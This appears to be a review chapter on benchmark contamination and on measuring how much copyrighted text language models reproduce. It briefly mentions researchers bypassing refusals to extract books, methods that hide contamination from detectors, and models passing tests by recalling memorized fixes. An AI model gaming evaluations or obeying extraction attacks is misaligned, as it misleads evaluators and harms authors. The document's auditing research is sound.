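The definition of a duplicate is also broad. Spiesberger and colleagues classified 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs as different problems solved by the same algorithm. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the numbers of zeros and ones in any part of a binary string. Its match is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same method solves both, but someone who knows the second solution still has to notice that it applies to the first. The second judge's instructions were looser than the definition and allowed a match if the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. Xin, by contrast, did not count a problem as contamination even if it used the same template with different numbers.

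A narrower definition would include only near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations, including those into another programming language. About 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of a sample of the MBPP pairs fit this definition. If every pair the filters removed also fit it, the best single method would have found 24% of such pairs for CodeForces, and all the methods together would have found 40%. The likelihood ratio for the best method would then be 0.77, close to the 0.71 for the n-gram rule in Xin's study.

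The headline figure therefore overstates the case against n-gram filters on CodeForces. The case hardly changes for MBPP, because all the methods together would still have found only about 2% of the narrower group. Even on CodeForces, some near-verbatim restatements escaped. They made up 15.3% of the pairs, but the combined methods removed only 10.9% of all pairs, so at least 29% of these restatements got past every filter.

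Another objection is that many MBPP problems are standard exercises. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list (turns a list containing other lists into a single list), and the researchers found a training text that does this with different code. Others ask for the volume of a sphere or the even numbers in a list. Any large collection of code will contain such functions, even if nobody has copied the benchmark, so their presence does not show that the test leaked. A model that learns to flatten lists from thousands of examples has learned a general skill.

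The researchers' estimate supports this objection. They calculate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. If each example matched only one of the 257 problems, about one training example in ten would duplicate some benchmark problem. The problems are much more likely to be generic, with the same examples matching several of them.

This overlap may be acceptable in a test of basic programming, but it is a problem in one meant to measure how well a model solves unfamiliar tasks. An auditor cannot determine from the search alone whether the duplicates raised the score.

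### Verbatim copies still get through

Spiesberger and colleagues also found that the data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test. The Olmo 3 developers had reported a score on this test and have since corrected the error. The researchers came across the copies during their embedding search, but an ordinary string match against that dataset would also have found them.

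Exact copies are also common elsewhere. *Infini-gram mini* reports non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 benchmarks after an exact-match search of three large public corpora. Exact matching also takes little enough compute to run on all the training data, while embedding every document may take too much. Developers should therefore run exact matching first, on every dataset and every benchmark they report, and then use embeddings and a judge to look for reworded copies.

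### What developers disclose

Outsiders could find the ZebraLogic copies only because the Olmo 3 developers had published their training data. Of the nine models for which Zhang and colleagues found enough public information in 2024, four had open training data and five had a published analysis. The developers of three more supplied information when asked. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model reports and found that every method named in them relied on matching strings, except for a semantic method that the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned without giving details.

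Even published information can be hard to find. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces disclosures scattered across model descriptions, dataset descriptions and figure captions. It also notes that some Nemotron data was filtered with a Qwen embedding model, so the embedding model's mistakes affect which data stay in the training set. By contrast, the MegaMath dataset comes with a record of its decontamination for each benchmark.

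Developers who have already trained a model can remove suspect questions from the test instead. *IronLLM* (2026) describes using n-grams and embeddings to build cleaned versions of its benchmarks. For most benchmarks, the model's scores on the original and cleaned versions differed by no more than 2.5 points. But if the search misses a question's duplicate, that question stays in the cleaned test and counts as uncontaminated.

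A useful disclosure would list the datasets and benchmarks searched, the matching rule and the number of items removed. It would also include how many deliberately reworded questions the search found, as the Nemotron 3.5 report does, because without that figure readers cannot judge how strongly a lack of matches suggests that the benchmark questions are absent from the data.

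## Testing whether a benchmark score depends on exposure

Finding benchmark questions in the training data does not show whether they raised the model's score. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) call contamination "problematic" only if the model scores higher than it would have after the same training without the benchmark data. Outsiders can rarely retrain the model to check this, but they can compare its score with its scores on other questions or check whether it can reproduce details of the published benchmark.

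### New questions of the same difficulty

The simplest test compares a model's benchmark score with its score on similar questions that it cannot have seen. For GSM1k, an early example from 2024, the company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 school mathematics problems in the style of the GSM8K benchmark and matched them to the originals in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, which suggests that exposure had inflated their GSM8K scores. The strongest models of the time scored only slightly lower on the new problems than on GSM8K.

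This test works only if the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones. A new set that is three points harder makes an uncontaminated model appear to have memorized the benchmark, while one that is three points easier hides a real effect of that size. For a model that gets about 80% right on two sets of 1,200 questions, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, so chance alone could explain a gap below about three points. Once the new questions are published, later models may also train on them.

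Editing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Anthropic did this with CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and reported the results in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) A search for exact matches found most of the benchmark's question-answer pairs in the training data. Anthropic then edited 100 items by hand so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the edited items than on the originals, as did a Google model and an OpenAI model. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to the score.

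This is good evidence against simple recall, since a model that had only memorized the old answers should do worse when the answers change. But three models did better on the edited items. Those items may be slightly easier, which could hide a small contamination effect. With 100 items, a score near 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Where only the question changed, a model that had learned the chart from its training data would have the same advantage on both versions.

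For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with many images from textbooks and exams, Anthropic found a large fraction of the images in the training data but could not easily write equivalent questions. It left the score out of the system card.

An exam held after a model's training data ends avoids the problem of editing. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorized the problems from that data. It scored 97.6%, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. However, the olympiad has only six problems and no matched set of older ones, so it cannot show how much exposure raised Mythos Preview's scores on other tests.

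### Comparison with a reference benchmark

ConStat, which Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev published in 2024, compares models' scores on two benchmarks that need not be equally hard. The auditor tests many models on the suspect benchmark and on a reference benchmark that measures a similar ability, then fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the suspect benchmark from its score on the reference. A model that scores well above the curve may owe the excess to contamination. For example, if models that score 60% on the reference usually score 65% on the suspect benchmark, a model with the same reference score that gets 78% on the suspect benchmark has an excess of 13 points. The auditor resamples the questions and models to check whether chance could explain the excess.

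The choice of reference determines what the test can find. A reworded copy of the benchmark reveals when a model depends on the exact wording. New questions of the same type reveal when it depends on the particular questions, and a different benchmark for the same skill reveals when it has learned only this benchmark's style.

The method assumes that most of the comparison models did not train on the benchmark. If they all did, the curve already includes the inflation and no model stands out. Contamination of the reference benchmark can also hide an inflated score. Conversely, a developer who legitimately focused on one kind of problem may appear to have cheated.

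### Order, fragments and missing tools

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that uses the order of the questions in a benchmark's published file. For many benchmarks this order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to produce the questions in that order than in any other. The auditor calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in the published order and in many random orders. If the published order has a higher probability than all of 999 random ones, the chance of this happening without exposure is 1 in 1,000.

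A controlled false-positive rate is a major advantage, because most contamination tests rely on a hand-picked threshold. The rate is controlled only if the order of the questions is arbitrary, which it isn't in a file sorted by topic or difficulty. The test also needs access to the model's probabilities. A developer who shuffles the questions before training removes the signal, and so does ordinary data processing that splits or reorders files, as Dekoninck and colleagues point out. A higher probability for the published order shows only that the model was trained on the file, not that this training improved its score.

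In another test, the auditor gives the model part of a question and asks it to supply the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu's version, also from 2023, includes the name of the benchmark in the prompt and checks whether this makes the completion closer to the original. Like other extraction tests, this one depends on the model reproducing the wording, so it misses questions learned from a paraphrase and wrongly flags text that is easy to guess.

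A third approach removes something the task should require. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. When Anthropic ran it without tools or extended reasoning, it scored 24.0%. Some of these responses were long and contained deduction. Among the short ones, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic regards as a better upper bound on memorization. This figure could be too high, because the model may have learned some of the facts from sources other than the benchmark. It could also be too low if the model can recall some answers only after seeing a related search result.

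A developer who wants to hide contamination can evade many of these tests. Dekoninck and colleagues showed that contamination could raise scores by up to 15% while escaping every detection method they tried, including those that use the training data. Their models had learned the benchmark's content but not its exact wording, and most of the methods relied on wording or unusually high probabilities. The researchers suspect that most developers are merely careless, but reworded questions can also get into training data by accident.

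### Training on half a benchmark

All these tests check a finished model for the effects of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues, who found many semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, also deliberately contaminated the model to measure the effect. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 with LoRA on copies of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the training copies.

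The benchmarks were MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries), ZebraLogic (a logic test) and MBPP (Python exercises). The control benchmarks were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. They were meant to show whether any improvement spread to related tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | Half used for training | Other half | Control benchmark |
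|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**: none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic**: none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP**: none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
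| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on one half raised the score on the other half by up to 22 points, and all three kinds of semantic duplicate worked about as well as exact copies. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied questions, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves. The results on ZebraLogic were less consistent. Paraphrases hardly helped, and duplicates that combined three kinds of change lowered the score to about 28% on both halves. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic by mistake, so many of the questions in the other half were not new to it.

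Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. They have strong evidence that the gains spread within MuSR but weaker evidence that the gains stopped there, as they partly acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge tests science, not logic puzzles. HumanEval was the best-matched control, and semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on it by almost 12 points.

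The comparison with similar texts also has a weakness. To check whether topic similarity could explain the gains, the researchers chose the texts whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark questions. But the closest texts to MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found none that resembled a MuSR problem. For MBPP, the gain on the untrained half was 7.2 points with semantic duplicates and 2.4 with similar texts, and each score had a standard error of about 3.4 points. The results are therefore consistent with duplicates mattering more than topic, but they do not rule out that any problems in the MuSR format, with good worked answers, would have helped as much as the duplicates did.

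### A more realistic dose

To imitate accidental contamination, the researchers fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary training examples. For the contaminated models, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the benchmark. This matches the rate of natural duplicates they had estimated for MBPP. The table shows how many points higher the contaminated models scored than the clean ones after ten passes over the data.

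| Model | Questions with duplicates | Questions without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

All the differences are statistically significant, but the one for Olmo 3 is partly an artefact of its clean version getting worse. After five passes, the clean and contaminated versions did equally well on the questions without duplicates. The clean version then fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. The Qwen results are more convincing because the clean versions improved during training and still scored well below the contaminated ones.

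The experiment may also have exposed the model to more duplicates than training does in practice. The researchers took the duplication rate from MBPP's generic exercises and applied it to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. Duplicates of MuSR made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and after ten passes the model had seen 40 examples for each duplicated question. Probably few benchmarks are duplicated that much by accident. But the researchers point out that developers now produce large amounts of rephrased synthetic data, which could make duplicates more common than in Olmo 3's data.

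### Memorization or a narrow skill

A model cannot have memorized a question it never saw, even in paraphrase, so the gain on the other half of MuSR is a form of generalization. The model probably learned how MuSR stories work, what the questions are usually about and which steps lead to an answer. The effect of the exact copies of MBPP looks more like memorization, because they raised the score by 16.6 points on the copied questions and by only 2.4 on the rest.

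The score can mislead in both cases, because people usually treat a benchmark as a sample of something broader. A company that chooses a model for its MuSR score probably wants it to reason about contracts or incident reports. The company gains nothing if the model has memorized the answers, and may gain little if it has learned only to solve MuSR mysteries. If the company did need to solve such mysteries, the narrow skill would be useful and the score would be accurate. Spiesberger and colleagues take this objection seriously and warn against reading their results as proof that progress on benchmarks is an illusion.

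Several of the usual contamination checks can miss a narrow skill, including comparing the score on contaminated questions with the score on the rest. After training on exact copies of half of MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on the copied questions and 87.3% on the others. A developer who compared these figures would conclude that contamination had no effect, although it had raised both by more than 20 points. The model would probably score similarly on new questions in the same style. To detect the effect, an auditor needs a comparison outside the benchmark, as in ConStat. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

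### Contamination with little effect

Some contamination hardly changes the score. When Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 exact copies of some benchmark questions at the more realistic dose, it scored 51.2% on the questions without copies, compared with 51.0% for the clean version. The CharXiv result also suggests that a model can be exposed to most of a benchmark's questions and answers without its score depending on them.

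The effect of exposure can also fade with further training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt and colleagues repeated benchmark questions in the training data of small models. Even the effect of 144 repetitions could disappear if the models trained on more than five times the amount of data usually considered optimal for their size. Many modern models train on at least that much. A few copies early in pretraining may therefore matter little, but the effect of copies in fine-tuning data has less time to fade.

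### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A well-known recent dispute about exposure concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a real bug and the code from before the repair. It succeeds if its own repair passes hidden tests, which come from the original human repair. The code and the repairs are public, so both are likely to be in the training data.

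In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create, partly because some of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails.

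The other reason was contamination, which the faulty tests make worse. When a test requires an arbitrary name, a programmer who has not seen the original fix is unlikely to guess it, but a model that has memorized the fix can reproduce it. Passing such a task is therefore better evidence of exposure than of skill. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning gave the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

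OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could see the original repair and adjusted its approach based on the models' answers. All three models reproduced repairs or descriptions from some tasks. The clearest example came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which gave the changed lines of code and their line numbers when given little more than the task's ID.

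Other examples are less conclusive. When a prompt to GPT-5.2 quoted the description's statement that the software should not query the database if the username is missing, the model wrote the original two-line repair. Much of the repair follows from that hint, although it also checks for a missing password, which the hint does not mention. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, but OpenAI reports no control with tasks that the models could not have seen, and does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. The test shows that exposure happened, but not how many points it added to the models' scores.

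### Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. It also acknowledged signs of memorization in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. In one task, Mythos Preview developed and tested its own fix, then exactly reproduced the original fix's helper functions, apparently from memory.

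To find out whether memorization explained the improvement, Anthropic proceeded as follows:

1. A Claude model compared every repair with the original and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the repair was memorized. It looked for signs such as identical comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
2. A simpler program flagged long comments that matched the original word for word.
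3. Anthropic removed a task for all the models if any attempt by any of them exceeded the cut-off.
4. It recalculated the scores and repeated the process across the full range of cut-offs.

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

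The main objection is that this conclusion depends on how well the auditing model recognizes memorized repairs. In *anthropic-error*, the GitHub user kmdupr33 simulated a case in which the conclusion would be wrong. An older model solves about 80% of 500 tasks. A newer model also solves about half of the remaining tasks, and each of these additional tasks receives a higher memorization probability than it had for the older model. The newer model's whole lead therefore comes from tasks with more signs of memorization. Filtering the tasks by the higher of the two probabilities, as Anthropic did, reduces the expected lead from 10 points to about 4.5 at a cut-off of 0.7 and to about 3 at 0.5. A lead that remains after filtering therefore does not by itself rule out memorization.

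Mythos Preview's lead shrank proportionally less than this, which counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. But a less sensitive auditor could produce the same result. Suppose the 13-point lead on SWE-bench Verified consists of 65 tasks, all of which Mythos Preview memorized. If the auditor catches 21 of them and wrongly flags 22 of the other 435 tasks, it removes 8.6% of the benchmark. The remaining lead is 44 out of 457 tasks, or 9.6 points, which is within the range Anthropic reports. So an auditor that catches only about a third of the memorized repairs could make a lead due entirely to memorization look robust. Trying many cut-offs does not solve this if some memorized repairs look no more suspicious than original ones. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but gives no figure for their sensitivity.

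A second difficulty is that Mythos Preview passed at least about 52 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty, since it failed only about 30 tasks per run. Opus 4.6 failed about 96, so it may have failed all 82. Some of the 82 may just be very hard, and a strong programmer can sometimes guess a name from a project's conventions. Still, recall is a natural explanation for part of Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic's own graph is consistent with this. When flagged tasks were returned to the benchmark, Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same, while the other models' scores fell. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder ones.

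Anthropic's best reply, which does not depend on the auditor, is its report of similar gains on internal programming benchmarks that are in no training data, though outsiders cannot check them. The olympiad result is also evidence of a real improvement in ability, at least in mathematics. Memorization therefore probably does not explain most of the lead over Opus 4.6, but the 93.9% score probably overstates how often Mythos Preview could repair comparable bugs it had never seen.

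### What developers report now

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and had not elicited a complete repair. It later withdrew that recommendation because of the quality of the tasks, not contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The withdrawal leaves developers without an agreed replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI labels "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page describing the research group's own tests on the benchmark.

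Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, omits results for SWE-bench Verified but still reports a score of 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, the model must have passed more than a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or recall. The system card also reports a score of 67.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination, though Anthropic found that DeepSWE's hidden tests sometimes reject valid repairs. The card's capabilities chapter has no separate section on contamination, whereas the Mythos Preview card does have one.

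Memorization remains a problem in benchmarks built from public code fixes. Endor Labs, a security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 programming tasks that measure whether a model writes secure code. It counted 38 cases of cheating and attributed nearly all of them to fixes the model remembered from training. The company also says that no instruction in the prompt can prevent this recall.

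## Measuring how much copyrighted text a model reproduces

Shared wording matters more in copyright audits than in privacy or benchmark audits. A synthetic medical note can expose a patient without repeating a phrase, and a reworded test question can inflate a score, so overlap in those audits is only a rough sign of harm. In copyright, literal copying is itself a legal concern, so a long match between a model's output and a novel is direct evidence for a claim.

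A low score is less useful because it covers only the outputs that the auditor collected. A lawsuit may also concern the model's weights, the outputs other people could obtain, or the copying of a plot. Cooper warns against confusing memorization and extraction with market substitution, in which people use a copy instead of buying the original, so an audit may have to address all three separately.

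| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it | What low overlap under ordinary prompts shows |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weights hold the work? | The probability the model gives to the work's text | Very little |
| Can someone extract it? | Many attempts, with prompts chosen for the purpose | Only that ordinary prompts rarely succeed |
| Does the output infringe or replace the work? | A comparison of wording, plot and characters, and evidence about sales | That these outputs contain little literal copying |

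### Choices that affect the result

The auditor first has to choose which works to test. Courts generally judge infringement one work at a time, but most research on memorization reports an average over a sample of training data. An average of 1% could mean that a model memorized two of 200 books completely and nothing from the others, so an author who wants to know about one novel has to test that novel.

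The measured amount of reproduced text depends just as much on the prompts. One user may ask for a new story, another for the lyrics of a named song, and a third may paste in the first page of a novel and ask for the next. A researcher may search for the prompt that elicits the most copyrighted text. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts. The number of samples also matters, because a passage missing from one output may appear in the next.

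The auditor can test either the bare model or the product built around it. An output filter can lower n-gram overlap without changing the model's weights, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter. Testing the product is relevant to what customers receive, but it is a poor test of what the model has memorized.

Finally, the auditor has to choose a measure that fits the claim. Searching for exact copies can test whether a model reproduces sentences, but testing whether it reproduces a plot requires comparing events and characters.

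### Whole books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that spread through file sharing. Several developers used Books3 as training data.

They applied the probability calculation of Hayes and colleagues to 100-token passages, using the first half of each as the prompt and starting a new passage every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating the second half from the first, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

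By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. When the researchers gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter* and decoded without randomness, it wrote nearly the whole book.

Counting only exact copies can make extraction look much harder than it is. If a model has a 0.1% probability of producing a passage word for word, a user would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get it. But the researchers report that in later work they could often get a nearly exact version of such a passage in a single attempt, again without randomness.

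Given these results, developers cannot accurately say that their models hold only general statistical patterns, but authors also cannot assume that every model holds a copy of every book. The differences between books also make it harder for one group of authors to sue on behalf of all the others, because evidence about *Harry Potter* proves little about a less famous novel.

The models in the study simply continue a text, without a product's filters or the training that makes a model behave like a chatbot. The results are good evidence about the weights and about what someone running the model at home could extract, but weaker evidence about commercial chatbots.

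### Near-verbatim recall from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They chose 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well. Eleven were still in copyright in the United States. They gave each model a short opening, typically the first sentence or two, and repeatedly asked it to continue, so the model produced all the text after the opening.

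Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the direct request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, and the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. The results for those two models therefore show what a determined person could extract rather than what an ordinary customer would receive.

An output as long as a book is unlikely to match the original exactly, so Ahmed and colleagues used a measure called near-verbatim recall. They calculated it as follows:

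1. Find the runs of words that occur in both the output and the book, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two words separate them, then discard every block with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining blocks if at most ten words separate them, then discard every block with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Divide the number of matching words left by the number of words in the book.

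The gaps must also be similar in length in both texts. Suppose the model copies 80 words, changes three and copies another 60. Step 3 joins the two runs into a block of 140 matching words, all of which count.

The measure can also miss extensive copying. If the model changed three consecutive words in every 15, the unchanged runs would be only 12 words long. Step 2 would discard them all, and the score would be zero even though 80% of the words were intact. A search for shared 10-grams would find those runs. A poem or chorus of fewer than 100 words would score zero even if the model reproduced it perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues accepted such misses to avoid counting coincidences, so the score is strong evidence of extraction when high but only weak evidence against it when low.

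The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost is what the researchers paid to have the model continue the book after the opening.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

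The book was an extreme case. Most experiments on copyrighted books gave a score of 10% or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of which, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, were still in copyright. The researchers used different settings for each model and mainly reported the run that extracted the most, so the table does not rank the models by risk. All four models are now old, and the results may not apply to their successors.

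As a control, the researchers tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data of all four ended. None of them could continue even its opening. This is some evidence that the long matches came from memorization, although one novel is a small control.

A low percentage can still represent a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but those 3,700 or so words were more than the roughly 3,200 that GPT-4.1 reproduced from *Harry Potter*, where it scored 4.0%. An audit should report the number of copied words and the longest block as well as the percentage.

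GPT-4.1's 4.0% score also depended on when it stopped. It refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, so the score does not show how much of the book it had memorized. Starting from other chapters could reveal memorized text that the main test missed.

On *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 scored 0%, but its output included Ser Waymar, a character from the book's opening, facing pale creatures called the Others in a snowy wood. The researchers cited this as an example of text that was not extracted. They noted that all four models often reused plot elements and names this way, but did not measure how often.

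### Copied plots and characters

Copyright also covers more than exact wording. In a 1930 case that courts still follow, an American judge explained that a plagiarist could avoid liability by making small changes if the law protected only the literal text. Anyone may use facts and general ideas, but copying a detailed sequence of events or a set of characters can infringe.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured both literal and non-literal copying in *COPYBENCH*. For literal copying, they gave models 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared the output with the novel's next 50 words. They counted an output as a copy if its ROUGE-L score, which allows for gaps between matching words, was above 0.8.

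For non-literal copying, they used 118 novels with published study guides. They gave a model the beginning of a story based on an event in one of the novels and asked it to write an original story. Then they counted how many of the novel's main events and characters appeared in the model's story, excluding characters named in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of outputs that passed their thresholds of five events and three characters.

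| Model | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 70B with an n-gram filter | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3 70B trained to follow instructions | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The filter, of the kind Ippolito and colleagues had designed to block verbatim copying, removed 94% of the literal copying by Llama 3 70B but had almost no effect on its copying of events or characters. Training the model to follow instructions reduced all three kinds of copying. GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters, so measuring only literal copying would have made the newer model look safer in every respect.

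The columns are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different books, prompts and thresholds for each kind of copying. The event counts are also unreliable. When people checked a sample, only 68% of the events the automatic method found were really in the stories. The researchers did not test novels that the models could not have seen, so some of the shared events may be what usually follows such an opening.

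Shared character names are harder to explain as coincidence, since a model is unlikely to guess several of them. But it could have learned them from a review, a film script or the study guide itself. The test is therefore better evidence about whether an output resembles a novel than about whether the weights contain the novel's text.

Later work has not produced an agreed measure of non-literal copying. *ISACL* (2025) uses the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B to predict copying. The predictions were less accurate for paraphrased copying than for literal copying, although the paraphrase dataset was also smaller.

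*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) proposes having a language model judge similarities of style and structure, with European copyright law in mind. It cites an earlier tool whose ratings of plot and character similarity correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85. That is good enough to select outputs for a person to read, but not to decide whether they infringe. Similarity of style may also be legally irrelevant in some countries. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the court said that style is not copyrightable, according to the US Copyright Office's summary of the case.

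### What models reproduce when nobody is trying

Most extraction studies measure what a model can reproduce when someone deliberately tries to extract text from it. A developer accused of distributing copies to its customers may reasonably ask how often the model reproduces text in ordinary use.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models with public training data: Comma, OLMo 3 32B, and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma with further training on mostly Danish text. They sampled 200,000 outputs in all, each up to 256 tokens long, and searched the whole training corpus for matches with each one.

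To compare ordinary prompts with an attack, they calculated

propensity score = copying under ordinary prompts ÷ (copying under ordinary prompts + copying under attack)

The attack here was the usual one, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training document. Copying was measured with an adapted form of near-verbatim recall. A score of 0.5 means that the model copied equally with no prompt and under attack. Comma's recall was 0.035 with no prompt and 0.029 under attack, so its score was 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.029), or about 0.55.

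The table gives the range over four combinations of model and training data.

| Prompt | Outputs containing a copied run of at least 50 tokens | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| No prompt | 1.9% to 41.4% | 0.51 to 0.74 in three of the four |
| Opening of a training document (the attack) | 9.0% to 13.6% | – |

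When the prompt was a normal sentence, the models copied far less than under attack. A score of 0.20 means the attack produced four times as much copying, and a score of 0.02 means about 50 times as much. With no prompt, the models usually copied about as much as under attack, and OLMo 3 copied clearly more. A single common word, such as "The", usually had a similar effect to no prompt.

Most of the long copies produced without a prompt were software licences, code, templates and old newspaper notices, which few authors would sue over. But some copied runs occurred only once in the training data, so repeated boilerplate does not explain all the copying. Comma produced such a run in 6.6% of its outputs without a prompt and in 5.1% under attack.

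Repeated sampling also revealed more copying, with 3.3% to 7.2% of the everyday sentences leading to at least one long copy across ten outputs. A developer with millions of users would therefore distribute some copied text if its models behaved like these, even under the least risky kind of prompt.

The study also shows that a test can miss copied text if it compares an output only with the rest of the document that supplied the prompt. Under attack, the models wrote the document's true next 50 tokens in 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, and most of the long matches came from other documents. The Portuguese researchers and the TildeOpen developers both used this narrower comparison, so they could not have detected text copied from other documents.

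Barmina and colleagues tested only models without chat training and used no prompts that name a work or its author. Such prompts are common in ordinary use and may be much more likely to produce a copy. The researchers also stress that a low propensity score does not show that any particular work is safe.

### How courts have used the evidence

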